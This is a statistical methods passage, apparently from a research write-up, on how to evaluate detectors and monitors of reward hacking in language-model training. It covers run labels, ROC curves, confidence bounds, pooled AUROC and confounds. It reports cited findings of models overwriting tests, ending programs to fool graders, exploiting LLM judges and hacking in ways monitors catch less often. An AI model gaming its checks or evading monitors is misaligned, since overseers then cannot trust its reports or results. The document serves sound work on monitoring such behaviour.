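| Keep the original labels | 278 | 275 | 14 | 5.1% |
| Remove the ten with marked passages | 278 | 265 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Relabel the ten as hacking | 288 | 265 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Relabel only the three strongest cases | 281 | 272 | 11 | 4.0% |

The descriptions of the 14 cases do not support relabeling all ten. In at least six, the model considered an exploit and then rejected or abandoned it, so the hacking alarm was false. But of the responses in the three strongest cases, one committed to an exploit and ended before giving an answer, one included code to alter the test report, and one called a command that ends the program, which may or may not have fooled the grader.

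Relabeling only flagged responses also favors the detector, because it turns false alarms into hits and never creates a miss. A fair relabeling would apply the same rule to the 261 honest responses that the monitor did not flag. If 30 of those also contained marked passages, the TPR would fall from 100% to 288/318, or about 91%.

Before splitting their data, Ustaomeroglu and Qu removed 24 responses in which the model committed to a hack but gave no final answer. About seven of these would have fallen into the test set. If those seven had stayed in with the label "honest" and the monitor had flagged them all, the FPR would have been 21/282, or 7.4%. Removing ambiguous cases is reasonable, but the number removed should be reported with the FPR. The alarm rule was also exploratory, and they set its threshold partly by inspecting the trained model's outputs, so the FPR on new data could be higher.

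The starting model provides a cleaner set of negatives. A manual review of flagged responses confirmed five hacks among 1,995 responses (0.25%). That much contamination would add at most 0.25 percentage points to the measured FPR. However, a model before training is a poor control for policy drift.

### Hackable runs in which no hacking emerged

Even with perfect labels for responses, a hackable run in which hacking never takes over is neither a positive nor a control for a run-level detector. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for example, hacking never took over in six of the ten runs from which the researchers removed hacked responses.

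Hackable runs in which the model doesn't hack need their own category. Suppose the model hacks in six of ten hackable runs, and a detector flags all six. The detector also flags one of the other four hackable runs and one of ten control runs.

| Treatment of the four runs without hacking | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as positives | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Count them as controls | 6/6 | 2/14 |
| Report them separately | 6/6 | 1/10 |

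In the last row, the researcher would add that the detector flagged one of the four runs without hacking. These runs have the same prompts, grader and settings as the runs with hacking, so a detector that flags most of them may be reacting to the environment instead of to hacking.

The line between control and positive runs is partly a matter of choice. Deng and colleagues set the onset of hacking at the first step where at least half of the responses hack. If a run never reaches that level, they set its onset to the last step of training. This is convenient for comparing predicted onset times, but in a detector test it would count a run without an onset as a positive.

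A run can contain many exploits without reaching the threshold for being labeled a hacking run. With 256 responses per step, a run whose hacking rate peaks at 40% produces about 100 exploits in its worst step. These are still positives for a detector that scores individual responses, however the run is labeled. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold before looking at the detector's scores, and report each run's length and highest hacking rate.

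A check for hacking should count attempted exploits separately from successful ones. In one of the runs from which the researchers removed hacked responses, most of the remaining responses either tried and failed to overwrite the tests or overwrote them but also included a correct solution. Counting only successful exploits among the responses used for training would have made this run look clean just before hacking broke out. If a detector flags a run without confirmed hacking, a researcher can check the flagged responses for such attempts and continue training from the last checkpoint to see whether hacking follows.

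## Computing the ROC curve and its uncertainty

Once the hackable and control runs have reliable labels, computing a ROC curve takes a few lines of code. Deciding what to count as one case and how much to conclude from a handful of runs is harder.

### From many scores to one per run

A detector may produce thousands of scores during a training run, but a run-level ROC curve needs one score per run. The procedure has five steps:

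1. Fix the level of classification. If an alarm would stop a training run, each run is one case.
2. Choose a window of training steps and the checkpoints to score within it. Use the same window and checkpoints for hackable and control runs.
3. Reduce each run's scores in the window to one number, such as the maximum.
4. Lower the threshold past each of these numbers in turn, and record the shares of hackable and control runs that score above it.
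5. Report the whole curve, the AUROC and the TPR at a stated low FPR, with the number of runs of each kind.

Using a run's maximum score corresponds to a monitor that raises an alarm when a checkpoint first scores above the threshold. An average can obscure hacking that starts late. If a run scores 0.2 for 350 steps and 0.9 for the last 50, its maximum is 0.9 but its average is only 0.29.

The same procedure works for rules that require several high scores. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's rule for responses requires at least 20 tokens to score above 0.7. This is equivalent to using each response's 20th-highest token score as its score and setting the threshold at 0.7. Varying the threshold gives a ROC curve for responses.

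A detector with a low token-level FPR can still have a high response-level FPR. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their detector with two simpler ones, setting the simpler detectors' thresholds so that all three produced the same number of false positives on non-hacking validation tokens, 1,190 out of 449,708 (0.265%). At that rate, an honest response of 2,000 tokens would average about five false positives, well below the 20 needed for an alarm, but one of 10,000 tokens would average about 27. Detectors with the same token-level FPR can also have different response-level FPRs, because one may concentrate its false positives in a few responses.

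The reasoning monitors that Wang, Hao and colleagues tested read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints per run. The predicted onset is the earliest suspicious checkpoint that later checkpoints support. This rule gives a yes or no for each run, so each monitor has only one point on a ROC plot. The monitors also report their confidence at each checkpoint, so a researcher could use the second-highest confidence as the run's score. A high score would still require two suspicious checkpoints, but the researcher could vary the threshold to trace a curve.

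### Longer windows raise more false alarms

A maximum can only rise as the detector checks more steps. This constructed example gives the highest score so far in five control runs:

| Control run | By step 100 | By step 200 | By step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.50 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

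Even with the same detector and threshold, the FPR for runs depends on the length of the window and the number of checkpoints in it, so it means little unless both are reported. Keeping a run's FPR at 5% over 40 checkpoints with independent errors would require an FPR of about 0.13% per checkpoint.

Unequal numbers of checkpoints per run can make a useless detector look informative. Suppose a detector assigns random scores, and a researcher takes the maximum over 40 checkpoints in each hackable run and 20 in each control run. The highest of the 60 scores in any pair of runs is equally likely to come from any checkpoint, so it comes from the hackable run two times out of three. The AUROC is therefore 0.67 instead of 0.5. In general, the AUROC is *m*/(*m* + *n*) with *m* checkpoints in each hackable run and *n* in each control run.

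The window also has to be long enough for hacking to appear. In two of the six runs that Wang, Hao and colleagues evaluated, hacking began at steps 460 and 478. A window that ended at step 400 would contain no established hacking in either run, and a detector that correctly raised no alarm would seem to have missed hacking in both.

Running a detector several times on the same log also gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated some of their detectors' trials, averaged the predicted onsets and separately recorded the trials without an alarm. A run-level test needs a rule, fixed in advance, for combining such trials. If a detector wrongly flags a control run in 10% of trials, and an alarm in any one of three independent trials is enough to flag the run, the FPR is 27%.

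### Resampling whole runs

Ten control runs with 1,000 responses each provide 10,000 negative cases, but far less information than 10,000 independent cases would, because all the responses in a run share a training history. If the policy in one run develops an unusual style that the detector mistakes for hacking, hundreds of its responses may cause false alarms.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two responses from the same run are than two from different runs. With *m* responses per run and *N* in total, the effective number of independent responses is

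*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is just 0.05, the 10,000 responses carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. Sampling ten times as many responses from the same runs would raise that number to only about 200, whereas doubling the number of runs would raise it to about 392.

Running many seeds of one training recipe still tests only that recipe. Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the order of problems or the number of responses per prompt can greatly alter how hacking develops from the same starting policy, so we may learn little about one recipe from ten seeds of another.

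Separate runs are not always independent either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with the same checkpoint, judge and seed, but rejected answers that used one chosen hacking pattern. In two of the repeats, the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. The researchers did not pool the repeats with the main runs, because a pooled test "would count one outcome twice".

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for this dependence. With ten hackable and ten control runs, the researcher draws ten of each at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn run keeps all its responses. The researcher then recomputes the ROC curve and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the hackable and control runs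 share seeds, it makes sense to draw seeds instead of runs and keep both runs of each pair together.

*Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) applies the same method to medical data, resampling whole patients 2,000 times within each cohort (group of study participants). To compare two predictors, it evaluates both on the same resampled patients, so that random variation in which patients are drawn affects both equally. Comparisons between detectors should likewise use the same resampled runs for each detector.

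The five hackable and five control runs in the example from the first section, with an AUROC of 0.84, show how much one run can matter. Without the control run that scored 7, the AUROC would be 19/20, or 0.95. A standard formula gives the standard error of an AUROC directly:

SE² = *s*ₕ² / *n*ₕ + *s*꜀² / *n*꜀

Here *n*ₕ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of hackable and control runs. *s*ₕ² is the variance, across hackable runs, of the share of control runs that each one outscores. *s*꜀² is the variance, across control runs, of the share of hackable runs that outscore each one. In the example, these variances are 0.028 and 0.068, and the standard error is about 0.14. An approximate 95% interval therefore runs from 0.57, which would be a poor detector, to the maximum of 1, which would be a perfect one.

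### What a few silent controls can prove

The bootstrap fails when a detector raises no false alarms. Every resample of ten silent control runs also contains ten silent runs, so the interval for the FPR runs from zero to zero. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance that *n* independent control runs are all silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

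*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten silent controls, the bound is about 26%. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all control runs would still have a 5.6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The binomial distribution gives similar bounds when there are some false alarms:

| Control runs | False alarms | Measured FPR | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
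| 10 | 1 | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% | Just under 5% |

Showing that a detector's FPR is below 5% therefore takes 59 control runs if none causes an alarm, or 93 if one does. In the LeetCode environment, 59 runs would take roughly 470 to 710 chip-hours.

Existing studies have far fewer runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda used ten seeds per condition, which is a lot for this research. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies policies that learn to fool language-model judges. Its gold-reward control has two seeds, which it lists as a limitation. Two runs can be enough to show that the training recipe works with an accurate reward, but they cannot rule out an FPR of 75% for a run-level detector.

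With ten controls, the measured FPR also moves in steps of 10 percentage points. The lowest FPR above zero is 10%, so "TPR at 5% FPR" means the TPR at a threshold that no control run exceeds. Reporting the counts is clearer, for example that the detector caught eight of ten hackable runs and raised no alarms on ten controls. The TPR needs a bound too. If a detector flags all ten hackable runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its TPR is 74%.

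Small counts cause the same problem at other levels. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, the monitor's FPRs of 4% and 5% come from two false alarms among 47 prompts and two among 39. The upper bounds on these rates are about 13% and 15%, even if all the prompts are independent.

### Setting the threshold before the test

A ROC curve covers every threshold, but a working monitor needs a single threshold that the researcher sets without seeing the test runs. Picking the best-looking point on the test curve and reporting its TPR and FPR would make the detector look better than it is.

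*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a score intended to show that a model has learned how its proxy reward works before hacking becomes common. Averaged across runs, the score passes 0.35 near step 124, and the hacking rate reaches 25% near step 164. The paper calls the 0.35 threshold "descriptive" and reports that nearby thresholds give the same ordering. The 40-step lead is encouraging, but averaging smooths out brief peaks that could cause false alarms in single runs. To test the score as a warning system, a researcher would have to set the threshold in advance and then count how many individual control runs exceed it.

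The most direct method is to choose a target FPR and find the threshold that produces it on held-out controls. Wong, Engels and Nanda set their main thresholds at an FPR of 5% on validation data. They used examples from the training environment to calibrate the language-model judge, because they found it hard to calibrate accurately without them. The judge gives only whole-number scores, so many responses tie and only a few FPRs are possible, such as 2.1% and 3.5%.

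With few control runs, a threshold can have a high FPR even if none of those runs exceeds it. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* control runs, a new control run exceeds it with probability 1/(*n* + 1), or about 9% for ten controls, because the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This probability is an average over possible sets of controls, and some sets give a threshold with a much higher FPR. The chance that the true FPR is above a target α is (1 − α)ⁿ. For a target of 5%, this is 60% with ten controls and falls below 5% only with at least 59 controls.

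Controls used to set a threshold give a biased estimate of its FPR, because the researcher chose the threshold to fit them. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking*, a statistics paper, uses held-out negative cases to set the threshold and held-out positive cases to measure how many the classifier misses. A detector study also needs an FPR, which requires negatives that weren't used to set the threshold. If controls are scarce, say ten runs, the researcher can set the threshold on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each run has been tested once.

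For TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues instead used the untrained model's average score, because a separate non-hacking model would not be available in practice. That average reflects normal effort on the easiest problems, so a higher score on harder problems suggests the trained model is taking a shortcut.

This method needs no control runs, but a threshold set at the average score does not correspond to any particular FPR. If five honest responses score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.2 and one response is above it, giving an FPR of 20%. If they score 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.26 and four are above it, giving an FPR of 80%. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two alternatives: calibrating on a small set of tasks believed to have no loopholes, and using a percentile of the scores. Combining the two would let a researcher choose the FPR, at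 least for a model that resembles the untrained one.

Wong, Engels and Nanda found that accuracy measured before training poorly predicted accuracy once models were trained against the detector.

### Pooled and per-source AUROC in RH-Detect

Researchers often combine cases from several environments or datasets to get a larger sample. The AUROC then depends on comparisons between sources as well as within them. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

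pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

Here λ is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both cases come from the same group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in medical machine learning, gives a more detailed two-group version that treats each direction of the between-group comparison separately.

A constructed example shows why the direction matters. Suppose that a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 within each of two sources, A and B, but gives every response from A a higher score than any response from B. Each row below describes a test set with 100 hacks and 100 clean responses:

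| Source A | Source B | AUROC within each source | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hacks, 10 clean | 10 hacks, 90 clean | 0.80 | 0.954 |
| 50 hacks, 50 clean | 50 hacks, 50 clean | 0.80 | 0.650 |

In the first test set, 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs compare a hack from A with a clean response from B, and the detector ranks all of these correctly just by scoring A higher. In the second, it ranks 2,500 such pairs correctly but another 2,500 pairs incorrectly, because every clean response from A outscores every hack from B.

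RH-Detect, the benchmark that Quan and colleagues published in October 2026, lets a reader examine this effect with real detectors. Its main test contains 5,021 responses from six sources. Two of the sources, MALT and a dataset called TRACE (unrelated to the detector of that name), consist of long records of agents using tools. The results for the six detectors were:

| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average of per-source AUROCs | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 |
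|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

Pooling raises the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash by 0.019 and lowers that of GPT-5 Nano by 0.040. Quan and colleagues warn that a pooled AUROC can reward a detector for separating easy hacks in one source from easy clean responses in another. But the two columns also weight the sources differently. The average counts each source equally, while the pooled figure gives more weight to large sources:

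| Source | Hacks | Clean | Share of within-source pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 1,073 | 973 | 57% |
| Jozdien | 817 | 788 | 35% |
| TRACE dataset | 268 | 249 | 4% |
| MALT | 193 | 226 | 2% |
| Countdown-Code | 167 | 167 | 2% |
| Matonski | 50 | 50 | 0.1% |

Only 29% of all hack-clean pairs come from the same source, so λ is 0.29. MALT and the TRACE dataset get a third of the weight in the per-source average but contain only 6% of the within-source pairs. Qwen 3.5 Flash has an AUROC of 0.878 on these two sources combined and 0.978 on the other four combined. If its AUROC on each of the two were also 0.878, the other four would have to average about 0.976 to produce the reported per-source average of 0.943. Weighting the sources by their number of pairs would then give roughly 0.97, slightly more than the pooled 0.962. The different weights could therefore explain the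 whole increase from 0.943 to 0.962, even if comparisons between sources contributed nothing.

GPT-5 Nano does better on MALT and the TRACE dataset, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.805 on the other four combined, so the different weights probably help lower its pooled figure. Inconsistent score levels may lower it further. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a classifier can rank cases well within every group but have a lower overall AUROC because it ranks cases inconsistently between groups. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 Nano classified 90% of deception cases correctly but only 58% of reward-tampering cases. This gap could arise if typical scores differ between kinds of task. A researcher can separate the two effects by averaging the per-source AUROCs, weighted by number of pairs, and comparing the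 result with the pooled AUROC.

All six RH-Detect sources contain similar numbers of hacks and clean responses. Pooling is more likely to inflate the AUROC when the proportions differ between sources. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer screening model on American and British scans. It had an AUROC of 0.838 on the American test scans and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on both together. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American scans and 31.4% of the British ones, and the model gave British scans higher scores on average. In about 77% of all pairs of one scan with cancer and one without, the scan with cancer was British and the other was American. When the researchers sampled cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries during training, the separate AUROCs rose to 0.861 and 0.918,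 while the combined AUROC fell to 0.920.

The number of sources limits what a benchmark can show, just as the number of runs does. Quan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling prompts, keeping the hacked and clean responses to each prompt together. These intervals cover new prompts from the same sources, but not new sources. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model as a detector on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose by 0.036, but the change on individual sources ranged from a loss of 0.140 to a gain of 0.239. If the six sources are treated as a sample of possible sources, a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom gives a 95% interval for the average change of about −0.09 to 0.16. This interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that fine-tuning would help on a new source.

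A pooled AUROC is hardest to interpret when no pairs come from the same group. Bulut tested a method for predicting, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its answer would be correct. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than chance. The method was apparently measuring how hard each problem was. With only one attempt per problem, λ would have been zero and Bulut could not have detected this. λ is also zero if all the hackable runs come from one environment and all the control runs from another, and a detector could then achieve an AUROC of 1 by recognizing the environment.

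## How differences between runs inflate detector accuracy

Quan and colleagues warn that pooling data sources can distort an AUROC. Confounding differences between hackable and control runs can also distort it, even when all the runs come from a single environment.

### A detector that responds only to drift

Suppose that a detector fires in 90% of high-drift runs and 10% of low-drift runs, whether or not the policy hacks. Suppose also that 80% of hackable runs and 20% of control runs are high-drift. With 100 runs of each kind, the results are:

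| | Hackable runs | Flagged | Control runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High drift | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Low drift | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

The TPR is 74% and the FPR is 26%. For a detector that gives only a yes or no, the AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.74 here. But the TPR and FPR are both 90% among high-drift runs and both 10% among low-drift runs, so the AUROC within each drift level is 0.5, no better than guessing.

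For a detector like this one, which responds only to drift, the AUROC is

1/2 + (difference in the share of high-drift runs) × (difference in the firing rate) / 2

or 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8/2 = 0.74. If either difference is zero, the AUROC returns to 0.5. Adding more runs does not help. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the AUROC would still be about 0.74, and its narrow confidence interval would make the detector look even more convincing.

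A confound can also hide a real signal. Suppose that a second detector fires in 10% of low-drift runs without hacking, that hacking adds 40 percentage points to this rate, and that high drift adds another 40. Within either drift level, its AUROC is 0.70. Its overall AUROC depends on how drift is distributed between the groups:

| High-drift share of hackable runs | High-drift share of control runs | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
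|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 82% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 80% | 58% | 42% | 0.58 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The lower rows are plausible when hacking spreads early, because the hackable run may then change little while its control keeps drifting. In the last row, a useful detector looks worthless. The researcher could not find this mistake by comparing runs with similar drift, because no drift level includes both hackable and control runs.

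### The main confounds

Drift is one of several differences that researchers should check:

| Confound | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Reward level and slope | Exploits earn full reward on tasks that the policy cannot solve, so reward rises faster and further |
| Policy drift | One run gets more useful training signal than the other |
| Output length | The exploit replaces a long solution with a short trick, or adds padding |
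| Entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) | The policy settles on one exploit and writes it almost the same way every time |
| Task difficulty | Hacking spreads on hard tasks, while many of the controls use easier ones |
| Prompt wording | Only the hackable prompts mention the loophole |
| Training data | The hacking model trains on examples of exploits and the control trains on unrelated text |
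| Instructed hacking | The prompt tells the model to hack in the positive cases only |

Hacking often partly causes the first four differences. If exploits are shorter than honest solutions, length helps detect hacking in that environment, but it may mislead in another environment or when honest training also shortens answers, as it did for Arunkumar and colleagues. Length can also affect token-level detectors that do not measure it, because they have more chances to raise an alarm on longer responses.

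Entropy is ambiguous for a similar reason. A policy that has learned to solve tasks honestly may become as predictable as one that repeats an exploit, so a detector based on the model's confidence needs to be tested against control runs with similar entropy.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained each hacking model until it earned more reward than the corresponding clean-trained model, so final reward would identify the hacking model in every pair. Reward is much less informative about individual responses once they all score highly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined responses with a reward above 0.85 and found that genuine and exploitative ones overlapped heavily. Above that threshold, there were 32 genuine responses and 74 exploits in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 10 and 109 in a test of bias toward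 long answers, and 2 and 303 in a coding test. Two genuine coding responses are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

### Differences in tasks, prompts and training data

Task difficulty would be a serious confound in the study by Lyu and colleagues, in which policies exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs, all on hard problems. If a researcher used only the 12 runs on easy problems as negatives, a detector that only recognized hard problems would have an AUROC of 1. Using all 24 runs without exploitation would lower the AUROC to 0.75, because half of those runs also used hard problems.

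The mix of tasks can also distort a comparison between two groups of hacks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, to follow written rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained both this model and the original in coding environments that rewarded hacking, and tested them on software tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. With thresholds set at an FPR of 2%, three language-model monitors all caught fewer hacks by the rule-trained models than by the original model.

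Khursheed and colleagues report that the rule-trained models appeared to hack on tasks where hacks were harder to catch. This could lower the share of hacks a monitor catches even if the models had not learned to hide their hacking. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of hacks on some tasks and 40% on others, regardless of which model wrote them. If 80% of one model's hacks are on the tasks that are easier to monitor, the monitor catches 80% of its hacks overall. If only 50% of another model's hacks are on those tasks, the monitor catches 65%.

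Prompt wording has caused similar problems for lie detectors. Many of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. *Position* (2026) tested existing probes on prompts that produced false statements without any intent to deceive. These prompts instructed the model to be sarcastic, give only wrong answers, adopt a persona such as a medieval peasant, or recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often had high FPRs on these prompts, which a control set of ordinary questions would not have revealed.

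Researchers often train such probes to distinguish an honest instruction from a deceptive one, then interpret the result as lie detection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often those two labels agree. If both instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate *d*ₕ under the honest one and *d*ₗ under the deceptive one, the agreement is

½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

With rates of 10% and 70%, the instruction and lying labels agree 80% of the time. If the model always obeys, they agree every time, and the data cannot show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction. To separate the two, the researchers inserted responses that stated no value, so the groups did not differ in lying. The probes still distinguished the instructions. The same test would suit a hacking detector whose positive prompts contain an instruction to hack. Researchers would keep the instruction and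 replace the response with text that cannot be a hack.

Differences in training data can be harder to notice because they don't appear in the test prompts. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of each of three models on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of hacking examples, and another on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. They then trained a classifier to tell which version had produced a set of activations. Both versions answered the same test prompts, so prompt wording can't explain the classifier's accuracy. But in the classifier's training data, hacking always coincided with fine-tuning on School of Reward Hacks, so the classifier may have learned other effects of that dataset, such as its style.

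Wilhelm and colleagues then tested versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. The classifier's average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, but this would happen whether it detected hacking or exposure to the dataset. Comparing the classifier's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of individual answers provides better evidence. The F1 scores from this comparison ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed versions, so the classifier's decisions did correspond to independently judged behavior. However, these scores do not give an FPR without the share of hacks in each test.

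### EleutherAI's early indicators of hacking

An EleutherAI study shows how much the choice of control model can contribute to an AUROC. EleutherAI wanted to predict which exploits a model would learn, before the model used them often. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on some types of coding exploit and tested it on others. An exploit type counted as positive if the model used it in more than 10% of its answers at any point during training.

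Their method, called reasoning interpolation, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any reasoning.
2. Let the donor reason before answering, and save the opening words of its reasoning.
3. Insert those words at the start of the original model's reasoning, and see whether it goes on to hack.
4. Estimate how often the model would hack without the inserted words. Each successful hack counts in proportion to *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the model would write those opening words itself and *q* is the probability that the donor would.
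5. Repeat this at several early checkpoints, and use the slope of the estimate as the score.

The slope matters because the estimates themselves were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a hacking rate of about 3 in a billion, but direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000.

EleutherAI compared this method with three others, using two early cutoffs:

| Method | AUROC, first cutoff | AUROC, second cutoff |
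|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The same method with a donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Opening words written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The evaluation had six positives and ten negatives. These fit eight exploit types in each of two models. The exploit-trained model passed the 10% threshold on six types and stayed below it on two. The control model, trained on general coding and math data, stayed below it on all eight. (The post also describes a second control model, but the counts leave room for only one.)

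EleutherAI reports only the overall AUROCs, but the counts are enough to calculate what a detector could achieve just by recognizing the exploit-trained model. The 6 positives and 10 negatives form 60 pairs. In 48 of these, the negative comes from the control model, and in the other 12, both cases come from the exploit-trained model. A detector that gave every case from the exploit-trained model the same high score would rank the 48 pairs correctly and tie on the other 12, with each tie counting as half. Its AUROC would be (48 + 6)/60 = 0.90, the same as the result at the first cutoff.

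This match does not prove that reasoning interpolation only distinguished the two models, because it could also have ranked all 12 within-model pairs correctly and misranked six of the other 48. The AUROC within the exploit-trained model could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The three other methods did worse on the same two models, so not every method could tell the models apart.

The AUROC of 1.00 at the second cutoff is stronger evidence, because it requires all 12 within-model pairs to be in the right order. But those pairs include only two negatives. If a detector separated the two models perfectly and ranked the eight exploit types in the exploit-trained model at random, it would place both negatives last with probability 1/28, or about 4%.

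The researchers recognized this problem, writing that the task "essentially required distinguishing the model trained to exploit from models not trained" that way. They also note that their training and test exploits shared a similar style, format and genre, while the control data differed in all three. Training on exploit problems might have made the inserted reasoning more natural for the model, and so raised the estimate even for exploits it was not learning. They call the results promising but inconclusive, and say that two negatives from the exploit-trained model are too few for confidence. They also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it made the learning curve more predictable.

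Early hacks in their data differ from typical test cases in another way. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 observed hacks had reasoning without words such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 hacks at a later checkpoint. The early hacks looked accidental, so a detector tested only on deliberate hacks could easily miss them.

### Instructed hacks and the choice of negatives

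Researchers often instruct a model to hack because they need many positive cases, but instructed behavior may be easier to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measured this difference for lies. Its detectors separated instructed deception from truthful responses with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROCs for uninstructed deception were only 0.53 to 0.72.

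Combining the two kinds of deception could hide this weakness. For the smaller of the two models tested, only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses (9%) came without an instruction. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on the instructed responses and 0.61 on the others would have a combined AUROC of about 0.96.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used instructions to collect hacks from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The dataset, which *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also uses, covers 331 environments in which at least one agent succeeded. It contains 3,632 hacks and 2,352 baseline records in which agents solved tasks without the instructions.

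They asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each record was, using only the baselines as negatives. They tested three versions of the hacks:

| Version of the hacks | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| Explicit references to hacking rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| All of the agent's commentary removed | 0.917 | 44% |

The baselines had the same average suspicion score in all three comparisons, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues reused the scores from the unedited baselines. If so, the judge in the last row saw commentary for the honest work but not for the hacks. If honest commentary reassures the judge, removing it from the baselines would raise their scores and might reduce the AUROC further. Editing both groups the same way would give a cleaner estimate of how much the judge depends on commentary.

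With these baselines, the instruction also perfectly predicts the label, because all of the positives and none of the negatives come from agents that received it. A detector that recognized only the effect of the instruction could have an AUROC of 1 without being able to tell whether an instructed agent hacked.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* tests its classifier with and without a harder group of negatives, consisting of agents that received the instruction but earned no reward by hacking. The table also includes an imaginary detector that recognizes only the instruction:

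| Negatives in the test set | Classifier AUROC | Classifier TPR at 5% FPR | Instruction-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 baselines | 0.965 | 91% | 1.00 |
| 219 baselines and 248 instructed non-hacks | 0.947 | 83% | 0.73 |

Both rows use the same 223 hacks as positives, so the classifier's AUROC against the instructed non-hacks alone can be calculated, and it is about 0.93. The classifier therefore detected more than the instruction, although the harder negatives reduced its accuracy.

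A language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.951 on the test with baselines only. At an FPR of 5%, its TPR was 71%, about 19 percentage points below the classifier's on the same records. The researchers did not report the judge's AUROC with the harder negatives, but its median suspicion score was 0.94 for the instructed non-hacks and 0.05 for the baselines. At any threshold below 0.94, the judge would flag at least half of the instructed non-hacks, for an FPR of at least 27% on the full set of negatives.

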